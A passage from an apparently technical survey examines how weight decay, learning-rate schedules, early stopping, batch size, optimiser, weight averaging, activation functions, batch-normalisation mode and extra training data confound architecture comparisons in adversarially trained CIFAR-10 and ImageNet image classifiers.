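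Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, adjust decay at every training step according to the strength of the classification gradient and the size of the weights. They report that this raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10% in relative terms over the best fixed decay they could find, or about 5 points for a network near 50%. If that gain holds generally, even an architecture comparison with a carefully tuned fixed decay leaves each network well below the robustness it could reach, possibly by different amounts. Ghiasi and colleagues also find that their method makes training less sensitive to the learning rate. Decay and learning rate are hard to separate in any case, because they appear only as a product in the formula for how fast normalised weights turn, $\sqrt{2\eta\mu}$. Two networks with the same decay but different learning rates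 therefore do not have the same effective regularisation.

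## Learning-rate schedules, stopping time and weight averaging

The learning rate normally falls during training. In adversarial training, a network is often most robust soon after one of these drops, and then gets worse. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed how large this effect is. A comparison between two architectures therefore depends on when each network stopped training.

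### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with PGD-10 for 200 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop, but averaged 48.6% over the last five epochs. Over the same period, clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% and the training loss on adversarial examples kept falling, so neither measure showed the decline in robustness.

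Robust accuracy also fell from its peak on other image datasets, by 6.6 points on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the decline on CIFAR-10 is more severe at larger perturbation bounds and fairly mild at 2/255.

Robust overfitting is different from catastrophic overfitting, which affects networks trained on one-step attacks. Those networks can suddenly lose almost all their robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack, and a stronger attack on the training images exposes the failure. Robust overfitting appears under the attack used in training, but only on images outside the training set.

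The usual remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to choose a ResNet-18 checkpoint. That checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on that set. They also tried penalties on the weights and two kinds of data augmentation, cutout (which masks part of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images). Without early stopping, none of these did as well as early stopping alone. Cutout finished at 51.2% and mixup at 50.9%.

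Early stopping also changed the ranking of training methods. TRADES had looked like a large advance on plain adversarial training, but its code stops early, whereas plain training usually ran to the end. Rice and colleagues evaluated both methods with and without early stopping. With it, plain training reached 56.8% and TRADES 55.0%. Without it, they reached 48.6% and 49.4%. If only TRADES stops early, it appears 6.4 points better.

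This did not settle which method is better, because the two also used different weight decays and perhaps different networks. Rice and colleagues say that both networks were WRN-28-10, but Pang and colleagues list the released TRADES network as a WRN-34-10. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with each method under one recipe, with early stopping for both. Against their stronger attacks, TRADES scored 51.91% and plain training 50.80%. The 1.11-point lead is more than four standard errors, so TRADES seems to have a real advantage, but a much smaller one than the mismatched comparison suggests.

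### Network size and the choice of checkpoint

Architecture comparisons have the same problem. Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their network and left the recipe unchanged (robust accuracy under PGD-10, in per cent):

| | Best checkpoint | Last five epochs | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| WRN-28-20 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 7.0 |
| Gain from width | 1.4 | 2.6 | |

Width helps in both columns, but almost twice as much in the second. The wider network overfits a little less here, and the gain from width at the final checkpoint includes that difference. Rice and colleagues don't report the spread across seeds, so the 1.2-point difference between the two gains is uncertain. The danger of mixing the columns is much clearer, because the wide network's final result is 5.6 points below the narrow network's best, while the wide network's best is 9.6 points above the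 narrow network's final result.

It is easy to compare models trained with different schedules and stopping times by accident. Of the 21 methods that Pang and colleagues surveyed, only two stopped training early. Among those that cut the learning rate in steps, training continued for anywhere from one to 150 epochs after the first cut.

Among smaller networks, a wider network can look less robust than a narrower one when their final checkpoints are compared, but more robust when their best checkpoints are compared. Rice and colleagues found that, across a range of widths, the robust error of the final checkpoint showed double descent, in which error falls as networks get larger, rises for a while and then falls again. The second fall began at a widening factor of about 5. The robust error of the best checkpoint kept falling as width increased.

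Larger networks sometimes overfit more than smaller ones, so size alone does not predict the direction of the bias. Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a wide residual network using TRADES with two schedules, their usual 200-epoch schedule and a 100-epoch one with learning-rate cuts at epochs 75 and 90. Both networks overfitted on the long schedule, but only the wide network did on the short one. Rice and colleagues suggest that the small network avoided overfitting because the short schedule in effect stops early and the network has limited capacity. Final checkpoints from the short schedule would therefore understate the larger network's advantage, the opposite of what happened with WRN-28-10 and WRN-28-20.

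It is safer to stop each network at its own peak in robust accuracy on validation images than to stop every network at the same epoch. Rice and colleagues saw the peak shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, while Gowal and colleagues saw it shortly after the second, with the same architecture, weight decay, batch size and schedule. A single training run produces all the checkpoints, so researchers can tune the stopping time separately for each architecture without retraining. With 1,000 validation images the standard error is about 1.6 points, but neighbouring checkpoints of one run presumably agree on most images, so their ranking is more reliable than this error suggests.

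Newer papers on training methods often report both checkpoints, and the choice between them can still decide the result. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares BETA with plain adversarial training, TRADES and two other methods on ResNet-18. BETA performs about as well as the others at the best checkpoint and clearly better at the last one, because it does not overfit. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) treats a small gap between the two checkpoints as a sign of success. The gap alone is a poor measure of quality, since a method can also close it by making the best checkpoint less robust. Rice and colleagues saw this with very strong weight penalties, which removed the overfitting but left the network less robust.

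### The shape and length of the schedule

Early stopping does not make the schedule irrelevant. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with three schedules and kept the best validation checkpoint each time. The multistep schedule divides the learning rate by ten halfway through training and again at three quarters. The cosine schedule lowers it smoothly from 0.1 to zero, and the exponential schedule lowers it every five epochs until it reaches 0.001. These were the robust accuracies, in per cent:

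| Schedule | CIFAR-10 only | With extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Multistep | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| Cosine | 47.49 | 57.87 |
| Exponential | 47.73 | 56.56 |

Without extra data, the score is 3.31 points lower with the cosine schedule. Doubling the width of this network gained only 0.98 points in the same study. An architecture paper that trains its baseline with a cosine schedule and its new design with a multistep one could therefore easily report a gain that has nothing to do with the design.

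Rice and colleagues found something similar with ResNet-18. They tried four smoother alternatives to the multistep schedule, and all four overfitted and had lower peak robustness. In their account, an abrupt cut in the learning rate makes robustness jump, while a gradual decline softens the jump without preventing overfitting. The timing of the schedules fits this explanation. Over 200 epochs, the multistep schedule reaches a learning rate of 0.01 at epoch 100, but the cosine schedule does so only at about epoch 159. By then the network has spent a long time at intermediate rates, where it may already have begun to overfit.

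The size of the learning-rate cut matters more than its exact timing. When Rice and colleagues moved the first cut from epoch 100 to epochs between 60 and 90, the best robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 fell from 53.3% to between 52.6% and 53.1%. Cutting the rate only to 0.05, instead of 0.01, lowered the accuracy to 50.7%. Cutting the rate to 0.006 raised the accuracy to 54.0%, so the standard schedule was slightly worse than the best one they tried for this network. Pang and colleagues found that warming up the learning rate at the start of training changed robust accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point on both ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10.

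The table may slightly understate how well the cosine schedule can do, because stopping a long cosine run early is not the same as planning a short one. The clearest evidence comes from ordinary language-model pretraining, where *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) found that intermediate checkpoints from long cosine runs were substantially worse than models trained with a cosine schedule tuned for that shorter length. If the same is true of adversarial training, a shorter cosine schedule might beat 47.49%. In one experiment that points that way, Rice and colleagues trained on a one-step attack for 50 epochs with a cyclic schedule, in which the learning rate rises and then falls back to zero. The final network scored 46.8%, slightly more than the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch multistep run (46.3%). But training for fewer epochs left the network undertrained, and training for more led to overfitting.

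At the original network size, extra training data reduces the cosine schedule's penalty from 3.31 points to 0.54. For WRN-70-16, trained with both extra data and weight averaging, Gowal and colleagues found the cosine schedule 0.24 points better than the multistep one. That difference is about the size of the noise between runs, so it shows that the penalty had disappeared but not that cosine is the better choice for large networks. The further change from a 0.54-point penalty to a 0.24-point advantage could come from the larger network, from averaging or from chance. The penalty still varies enough between recipes that the best schedule for one is not a safe default for another.

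The best training length also depends on whether extra data is used. With the multistep schedule and no extra data, a WRN-28-10 reached 47.25% after 50 epochs, 49.89% after 100, 50.80% after 200 and 50.16% after 400. The result can decline at 400 epochs even though Gowal and colleagues always kept the best checkpoint, because a longer run cuts the learning rate later, so its checkpoints at epoch 150 or 200 differ from those of a 200-epoch run. With extra data, the best length was 400 epochs (counted in passes through CIFAR-10), which gave 58.41%, compared with 57.37% for 200 epochs and 56.98% for 800. Gowal and colleagues varied the length at only one network size, so it remains unclear whether larger networks need longer or shorter training.

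Researchers still have not settled on one schedule. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) uses the multistep schedule of Gowal and colleagues, while *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses cosine annealing for 200 epochs and chooses a checkpoint by its performance on 1,024 attacked validation images. Both are reasonable choices, but copying a baseline trained with one schedule into a table of models trained with the other would mix the effect of the schedule into the comparison.

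### Batch size and optimiser

A larger batch means fewer steps per epoch. To compensate, researchers often multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size, which is known as the linear scaling rule. Pang and colleagues trained two networks with and without this correction. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-10, in per cent:

| Batch size | Learning rate | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 | Lead of WRN-34-10 |
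|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.1 | 53.58 | 56.60 | +3.02 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 52.20 | 52.90 | +0.70 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 50.69 | 50.17 | −0.52 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 52.52 | 56.09 | +3.57 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 53.36 | 55.49 | +2.13 |

Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 images at an unchanged learning rate lowers robust accuracy by 6.4 points in the large network and 2.9 in the small one. This wipes out the large network's lead, even though all the comparisons in the table are perfectly matched. A researcher who chose a batch size of 512 to make full use of the hardware, and left the learning rate alone, would conclude that the extra capacity was worthless. Scaling the learning rate reduces the drops to 1.1 and 0.2 points. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since it rises slightly in both networks when the batch grows at a fixed learning rate.

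Much of this may be the effect of weight decay in another form. Each step multiplies the existing weights by $1-\eta\mu$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ the decay. With $N$ training images and batches of size $B$, an epoch has $N/B$ steps, so over one epoch decay shrinks the old weights by a factor of about

$$e^{-\eta\mu N/B}$$

Quadrupling $B$ at a fixed $\eta$ therefore weakens decay per epoch as much as dividing $\mu$ by four. With a decay of 0.0005, batches of 512 and 256 should resemble a batch of 128 with decays of 0.000125 and 0.00025, respectively. When Pang and colleagues lowered the decay directly, WRN-34-10 scored 49.45% at 0.0001 and 52.08% at 0.0002, again under PGD-10. The batches of 512 and 256 scored slightly higher, at 50.17% and 52.90%, as expected from their slightly higher equivalent decays.

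The experiments of Gowal and colleagues fit the same explanation. Their WRN-28-10 performed almost the same with weight decay between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and with a batch size of 128 or 256 at a learning rate of 0.1 (50.80% and 50.74%). Larger batches also make the gradients less noisy, so weight decay is unlikely to be the full explanation. But the agreement suggests that a study should not vary batch size, learning rate and weight decay as if they were independent.

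Papers also differ in how they scale the learning rate with batch size. For a batch of 512, Pang and colleagues use a rate of 0.4, whereas the rule of Gowal and colleagues gives 0.2. At 0.2, Gowal and colleagues reached 51.68% robust accuracy with a batch of 512, which is 0.88 points more than with their default of 128. A batch of 1,024 gave 50.60%, so the gain at 512 could be partly luck. With extra data, the largest batch gave the best result, 58.41% compared with 56.71% for a batch of 128.

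A poor choice of optimiser can reduce robust accuracy as much as a poor choice of batch size. Most adversarial training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Pang and colleagues compared it with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. On ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.51% with SGD, 44.04% with Adam and 42.39% with AdamW. On WRN-34-10, the figures were 52.19%, 46.52% and 45.79%. Three variants of SGD scored within about half a percentage point of the standard version.

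The larger network has higher robust accuracy under all three optimisers, but not always higher clean accuracy. With SGD, WRN-34-10 classifies 86.07% of clean images correctly and ResNet-18 82.52%. With Adam, WRN-34-10 drops to 81.00% and ResNet-18 rises to 83.20%. A matched comparison with Adam would suggest that a larger network gives up clean accuracy for robustness, but this trade-off does not appear with SGD.

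Pang and colleagues report only one learning rate for Adam and AdamW, 0.0001, on a schedule that researchers had developed with SGD, so their results do not show that Adam is unsuitable for adversarial training. If they also kept the weight decay at 0.0005, each AdamW step shrank the weights only a thousandth as much as an SGD step did, which is close to no decay. A fair test would tune the learning rate and weight decay for each optimiser. This tuning matters most for vision transformers, which researchers usually train with AdamW.

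### Weight averaging

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's weights, $\theta'$, and moves it a little towards the current weights $\theta$ after every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Training continues from $\theta$, and only the evaluation uses $\theta'$. The average reaches back roughly $1/(1-\tau)$ steps, where $\tau$ is the decay rate, so $\tau = 0.9975$ gives 400 steps. Each training step depends on a small random batch, which makes the weights jitter, and averaging cancels much of this jitter. Gowal and colleagues add that averaging leads to flatter solutions, where small changes in the weights do little harm, and that it approximates an ensemble of networks with the compute of one.

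They tested nine values of $\tau$ on a WRN-28-10. The gain they quote without extra data is 1.41 points, at $\tau = 0.999$. They also measured gains of 1.51 points at $\tau = 0.9975$ and 1.30 at $\tau = 0.995$. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the three longest averages all help by a similar amount. Very short averages did not help. At $\tau = 0.95$, which covers about 20 steps, robust accuracy was 0.34 points below the baseline.

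The quoted gain with extra data is 0.73 points, at $\tau = 0.995$, but this figure is less reliable. The two neighbouring values of $\tau$ gave +0.33 and −0.22, and picking the best of nine noisy results would produce an apparent gain of almost 0.4 points even if averaging had no effect. At $\tau = 0.999$, the setting that gained 1.41 points without extra data, robust accuracy fell by 1.25. One likely reason is that the runs with extra data used batches eight times as large and had a quarter as many steps. An average over 1,000 steps covers about 5% of such a run, compared with 1.3% of a run without extra data, so it includes more outdated weights. A value of $\tau$ copied from another paper therefore needs adjusting for batch size and training length.

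Averaging also makes the choice of checkpoint less critical. Without it, robust accuracy has a short peak that early stopping can miss. The averaged network stayed near its higher peak for about 25 epochs, so choosing a checkpoint a few epochs too early or too late lowers robust accuracy only slightly. This helps when comparing architectures, because some networks may have sharper peaks than others, and a stopping rule that suits one may miss the peak of another. Averaging does not eliminate robust overfitting, because if the weights keep drifting in a harmful direction, their average eventually follows.

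*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that during catastrophic overfitting in one-step adversarial training, the averaged weights stay robust throughout the collapse of the current weights. It proposes monitoring robust accuracy on validation images and resetting the network to the averaged weights when that accuracy drops. Combined with a modified training method, this prevented the collapse in every run.

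For a WRN-28-10 without extra data, averaging improves robustness more than doubling the width does. A table that compares an averaged network with an unaveraged one therefore has a confounder as large as many architectural gains. There is no good basis for correcting for this by subtracting 1.4 points from the score of an averaged WRN-70-16 before comparing it with an unaveraged WRN-34-10, because Gowal and colleagues isolated the effect of averaging at only one network size.

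## Activation functions and batch normalisation

The activation function is the simple nonlinear function that a network applies to each value between one layer and the next. Without it, a stack of layers would amount to a single linear map. It belongs to the architecture in the sense that the network still applies it when classifying a test image, whereas weight decay, schedules and averaging affect the network only through its trained weights. But it usually has no weights, adds almost no arithmetic and takes about one line of code to change, so researchers tend to pick it the way they pick a learning rate. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, and Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as architecture. Pang and colleagues discuss it under training hyperparameters, and Gowal and colleagues under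 "other tricks".

Whether a study treats the activation function as architecture or as part of the training recipe changes how much robustness it credits to architecture. On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues measured 33.0% robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 with the standard activation, ReLU, and 46.0% for a ResNet-152 with a smoother one, SiLU. The whole 13.0-point gain is architectural if the activation counts as architecture. If it counts as part of the recipe, only the gain from depth is architectural, which is 6.4 points when both networks use ReLU and 3.7 when both use SiLU.

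### The case for smooth activations

The three functions that matter most here are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x),\qquad \mathrm{Softplus}_\alpha(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\big(1+e^{\alpha x}\big),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Softplus rounds off this corner, so its slope, $1/(1+e^{-\alpha x})$, rises continuously. A larger $\alpha$ makes the bend tighter. SiLU, also called Swish, is smooth too, but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs.

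Xie and colleagues argue that the jump in ReLU's slope at zero harms both the training attack and the weight updates. An attack step relies on the gradient at its starting point, and if the step carries many units across zero, that gradient is a poor guide to how the loss will change. The problem should be worst for a one-step attack, which they used for training. They evaluated their ImageNet networks with a 200-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

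In their most informative experiment the network itself kept ReLU throughout. They only replaced ReLU's slope with that of Softplus, at $\alpha = 10$, when computing gradients (ResNet-50, in per cent):

| Softplus slope used for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Training attack | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| Weight updates | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

Better weight updates raised robust accuracy almost twice as much as the stronger training attack did, and they also raised clean accuracy. All four networks compute the same kind of function at test time, so the 3.9-point gain comes entirely from the training recipe. Using Softplus in the network itself as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%. About two thirds of Softplus's 5.7-point gain over ReLU therefore came from how the network was trained, although a table of finished models would list the whole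 gain under architecture.

SiLU did best of the smooth functions, at 42.3%. Xie and colleagues also tested whether smoothness was the cause, since most smooth activations also differ from ReLU for negative inputs. They built a smooth function that, like ReLU, is zero for negative inputs, and it reached 40.3%. They also tested ELU, which follows an exponential curve below zero and is smooth only when its parameter equals 1. Raising the parameter to 2 creates a corner at zero, and this lowered its score by 7.9 points. The same change lowered the score of a version that stays smooth at every setting by only 0.5 points.

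This is good evidence that smoothness helps under their recipe. Their argument that nothing else can repair ReLU is weaker. Doubling the training length raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.8. They take this as a sign that longer training cannot make up for poor gradients, but robust overfitting also produces this pattern, and they mention early stopping only for a later set of networks.

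The activation also changed how much Xie and colleagues gained from larger networks and images:

| Change to ResNet-50 | Gain with ReLU | Gain with SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| Three times deeper | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Wider (ResNeXt-50-32x8d) | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Larger images (380 pixels) | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Deeper and wider, with larger images | 13.3 | 8.9 |

Every gain is smaller with SiLU, partly because the SiLU network starts from a higher score and has less room to improve. But extra depth also removes a smaller share of its errors under attack, 6.4% compared with 9.6% for ReLU. A study of depth that uses ReLU will therefore report a larger benefit than one that uses SiLU, even if the comparison within each study is perfectly matched.

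### Mixed results on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues found that the result only partly held on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-18, again trained on a one-step attack, Softplus gained 2.3 points over ReLU under AutoAttack, and GELU, another smooth function, gained 0.7. SiLU, which did best on ImageNet, was significantly worse than ReLU, and so was ELU. Training error was also higher than with ReLU, by 4.1 points for SiLU and 10.6 for ELU, so these networks underfit the data.

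Gowal and colleagues tried six activations on a WRN-28-10 with the ten-step attack (robust accuracy in per cent):

| Activation | CIFAR-10 only | With extra data |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| SiLU | 51.40 | 59.54 |
| Leaky ReLU | 51.00 | 58.55 |
| GELU | 50.66 | 59.37 |
| Softplus | 50.61 | 57.83 |
| ELU | 49.20 | 56.48 |

The paper's text reports gains from SiLU of 0.8 and 1.13 points. The second figure matches the table, but the table gives 0.60 for the first. A gain of 0.60 is about two and a half standard errors, which is not overwhelming evidence given that SiLU was the best of five alternatives. The 1.13-point gain, obtained with extra data, is more than four standard errors.

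Smoothness itself does not predict much here. Leaky ReLU has a small slope below zero but still has a corner like ReLU, and without extra data it beats three of the four smooth functions. GELU moves from 0.14 points behind ReLU to 0.96 ahead when the recipe changes. Gowal and colleagues suggest that ReLU remains a good choice. They also note that the earlier ImageNet result came from weak training attacks, where better gradients might matter more. Attack strength can't be the only difference, though, since SiLU failed on CIFAR-10 even with a one-step attack.

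Network size seems to matter as well. Pang and colleagues replaced ReLU with Softplus in three networks, and these were the changes in robust accuracy, in points:

| Training and evaluation | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 | WRN-34-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, PGD-10 | +0.72 | −0.16 | +0.27 |
| Plain adversarial training, AutoAttack | – | +0.51 | +0.38 |
| TRADES, AutoAttack | +1.45 | +0.08 | −0.18 |

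They conclude that small networks benefit more from smoothness. Most of these differences come from single runs and are too small to interpret, but the TRADES result on ResNet-18 is probably real, because a second pair of runs gave +1.39. As in the ImageNet results, the choice of activation function changes the gap between architectures. Under TRADES, WRN-34-10 beats ResNet-18 by 4.74 points if both use ReLU and by 3.37 if both use Softplus.

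Pang and colleagues also tested eight activations on ResNet-18 under PGD-10 and concluded that functions that never go below zero work better on CIFAR-10. ReLU scored 53.58% and Softplus 54.30%, while ELU, CELU, SELU and Tanh, which all take negative values, scored between 49.12% and 52.08%. But those four networks were trained with a weight decay of 0.00005, a tenth of what the others had, because the standard value made them much worse. Even a decay of 0.0001 lowers the score of a WRN-34-10 with ReLU by several points, so the comparison mixes the effects of negative outputs and low decay. Leaky ReLU and GELU also take negative values but kept the standard decay. Leaky ReLU trailed ReLU by only 0.33 points, about what one would expect from noise, but GELU trailed by 1.37, so the pattern may not be entirely an artefact.

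ELU and CELU are the same function when their parameter is 1. If Pang and colleagues used that value for both in the same experiment, the 0.71-point difference between the two scores must be due to chance, and it gives one measure of the experiment's noise.

### Tuning weight decay for each activation

Huang and colleagues suspected that earlier rankings depended on small networks and on hyperparameters fixed in advance. They compared ReLU with SiLU, Softplus and GELU, choosing the best weight decay for each from 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005, and then trained networks of many sizes with those values. Different activations worked best with different decays, generally higher ones. For the smooth functions, they also had to exempt the batch normalisation parameters from weight decay.

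Those parameters are a scale $g$ and a shift $h$ for each channel. If $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of a channel, batch normalisation turns a value $x$ into

$$z = g\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{v}} + h$$

and in most of the networks discussed here, the activation receives $z$. The shape of the functions suggests why decay on $g$ and $h$ would hurt only the smooth ones. Decay pulls both parameters towards zero and so shrinks $z$. ReLU doesn't mind, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$, and later layers can undo the scaling. SiLU has no such property. Near zero,

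$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) \approx \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z^2}{4}$$

so at $z = 0.1$ the curved part is only a twentieth of the linear part. A SiLU network with small $g$ and $h$ is close to a linear one and can't fit much.

This would explain several of the odd results above. ELU, CELU and Tanh are all close to the identity near zero, and all three needed very low decay. SiLU and ELU had high training error on CIFAR-10. Softplus with $\alpha = 10$ bends five times as sharply at zero as SiLU, which should make it less sensitive to a shrinking input, and it did well at the standard decay. The same mechanism might also help explain why SiLU succeeded on ImageNet, where Xie and colleagues used a decay of only 0.0001. However, none of these experiments isolates the mechanism.

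With the decay tuned and the exemption in place, Huang and colleagues compared the activations on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Their baseline recipe was TRADES for 100 epochs with batches of 128. ReLU did better than the smooth functions in most combinations of dataset and network size. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with an advanced recipe, TRADES for 400 epochs with batches of 512 and weight averaging. With that recipe, the smooth functions, particularly SiLU, did better than ReLU.

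This reversal is between two matched comparisons, and poorly chosen weight decay doesn't easily explain it. In terms of the model at the start, the interaction is larger than the architecture effect, so an average over recipes would be little help in choosing an activation and would mostly reflect how many recipes of each kind the researcher had included. The experiment also can't show which part of the recipe favors SiLU, because length, batch size, learning rate, averaging and attack step size all change at once.

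In a matched comparison of depth or width, every network should use the same activation, and the researcher should repeat at least part of the comparison with a second activation, since the gain from size can change. If the activation is under test or is part of a new design, one shared recipe isn't enough. For example, if a new block uses SiLU and the baseline uses ReLU, the activation would probably put the new block at a disadvantage under the baseline recipe and give it an advantage under the advanced recipe. Swapping the activations between the two designs would reveal this effect. If the recipe is tuned separately for each activation, and the advanced recipe is better for both, SiLU wins on CIFAR-10. However, the block that Huang and colleagues recommend uses ReLU.

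Later papers disagree about whether smooth activations are more robust than ReLU. *RCR-AF* (2025) presents them as more robust and credits their continuous gradients and negative outputs. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) tested eleven activations on ResNet-18 and found ReLU the best choice, but it measured robustness with FGSM, a one-step attack that networks can resist without being robust to stronger attacks. "Smooth" may also be too coarse a category. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out that earlier work had not isolated the effect of how sharply an activation bends. For Softplus, the maximum second derivative is $\alpha/4$, which is 2.5 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.25 at $\alpha = 1$, so two papers that report results for "Softplus" can be using functions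 whose maximum second derivatives differ tenfold.

### Batch normalisation during the attack

Batch normalisation uses the current batch's statistics in train mode and stored averages in eval mode. Weight updates normally use train mode and final tests use eval mode, but implementations differ on which mode to use for the attack during training. Zhang and colleagues switch to eval mode to generate the perturbations for TRADES, while Mądry and colleagues and Rice and colleagues stay in train mode.

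If batch normalisation is in train mode during the attack, each image's perturbation depends on the other images in its batch, and the attack targets a slightly different function from the one used at test time. Gowal and colleagues point out that batch size then affects the attack as well as the weight updates. Each forward pass in train mode also updates the running averages, so with a ten-step attack, ten out of every eleven updates come from unfinished perturbations. Pang and colleagues warn that this blurs the statistics the network uses at test time, and they recommend eval mode for the attack.

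They compared the two modes on six architectures with plain adversarial training (accuracies in per cent, robust accuracy under AutoAttack):

| Architecture | Clean, train mode | Clean, eval mode | Robust, train mode | Robust, eval mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52 | 83.48 | 48.51 | 48.75 |
| SENet-18 | 82.20 | 84.11 | 48.72 | 48.95 |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.38 | 86.33 | 51.58 | 51.24 |
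| GoogleNet | 83.97 | 85.26 | 48.73 | 48.83 |
| DPN26 | 83.67 | 84.56 | 48.50 | 48.30 |
| WRN-34-10 | 86.07 | 87.38 | 52.19 | 51.93 |

Eval mode raises clean accuracy in all six networks, by 1.2 points on average. Robust accuracy rises in three and falls in three, never by more than 0.34 points, and the average change is −0.04. WRN-34-10 and DenseNet-121 stay well ahead of the others in both modes. The other four change order, but they lie within 0.65 points of each other, so their order means little in either mode.

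The batch normalisation mode can change which of two similar architectures has the higher clean accuracy. SENet-18 is a ResNet-18 with an added module that reweights the channels. It is 0.32 points less accurate than the plain network in train mode and 0.63 points more accurate in eval mode. If the SENet used train mode and the ResNet used eval mode, the module would appear to lower clean accuracy by 1.28 points, and with the modes swapped it would appear to raise it by 1.59.

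The mode may matter more in other recipes. When Pang and colleagues combined Softplus with label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others, eval mode lowered the robust accuracy of WRN-34-10 by 0.8 points at both smoothing strengths they tried. For WRN-34-20, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.43 and 0.13 points.

Some kinds of normalisation avoid the choice by computing their statistics from one image at a time. Huang and colleagues tested two of these under their baseline recipe. Instance normalisation, which treats each channel of each image separately, scored 49.34% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.43% for batch normalisation. On Tiny-ImageNet, its robust accuracy was about half that of batch normalisation (8.18% against 16.25%). Group normalisation, which pools several channels, scored slightly higher than batch normalisation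 under PGD on CIFAR-10 (55.82% against 55.36%), but Huang and colleagues rank batch normalisation first overall.

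## Extra and generated training data

A common explanation of robust overfitting is that adversarial training needs far more images than the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. Researchers have added photographs from outside the dataset and images sampled from a generative model. Either can raise the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by more than seven points, while doubling the network's width adds about one.

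### Real images with guessed labels

Extra real images usually come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of thumbnail-sized pictures. These images have no CIFAR-10 labels, so researchers use a classifier's predictions as labels, which is called pseudo-labelling. In the procedure Gowal and colleagues describe, researchers first train a non-robust classifier on the clean CIFAR-10 images. They then remove duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images from the collection, run the classifier on the rest, and keep the highest-scoring images for each of the ten classes (50,000 per class for a set of 500,000). Finally, they adversarially train a new network on batches that mix original and extra images.

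A WRN-28-10's robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 58.41%, and its clean accuracy from 84.85% to 90.93%, when it was trained with 500,000 extra images that Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues had published in 2019. Each result is an average over ten runs, so noise does not explain the gains. The runs with extra images also used larger batches and processed twice as many images in total, but the experiments on batch size and training length described above suggest that neither change accounts for much of the gain.

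A gain of this size can easily hide a difference between architectures. Without extra data, Gowal and colleagues' best WRN-70-16 scored 57.14% under the same attacks, helped by TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU. The WRN-28-10 scored 1.27 points higher with the extra images, despite having about a seventh of the parameters and none of these refinements.

"With extra data" also covers quite different conditions. Gowal and colleagues repeated the extraction with another labelling classifier and varied the number of images (WRN-28-10, in per cent):

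| Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000, original set | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| 200,000, re-extracted | 90.95 | 57.29 |
| 500,000, re-extracted | 90.68 | 59.12 |
| 1,000,000, re-extracted | 91.00 | 58.89 |

Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images gained 1.83 points, and going from 500,000 to a million lost 0.23. Gowal and colleagues call the second increase detrimental because lower-scoring images are less likely to show anything from the ten classes. They may be right, but the drop is within the noise. The re-extracted set of 500,000 images gave a result 0.71 points higher than the original set, a difference of between two and three standard errors. A similar swap gained 0.81 points in a much larger network, apparently a WRN-70-16, so the advantage is probably real. Clean accuracy barely changed in any of these comparisons.

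The mix within each batch matters too. By default, half of each batch came from CIFAR-10. Since there were ten times as many extra images, the network saw each original image ten times as often as each extra one. Changing the mix to three original images for every seven extra ones reduced that factor to about four and gained 0.95 points. If this gain and the 0.71 points from re-extraction add up, two networks with the same architecture, both trained "with 500,000 extra images", could differ by 1.7 points.

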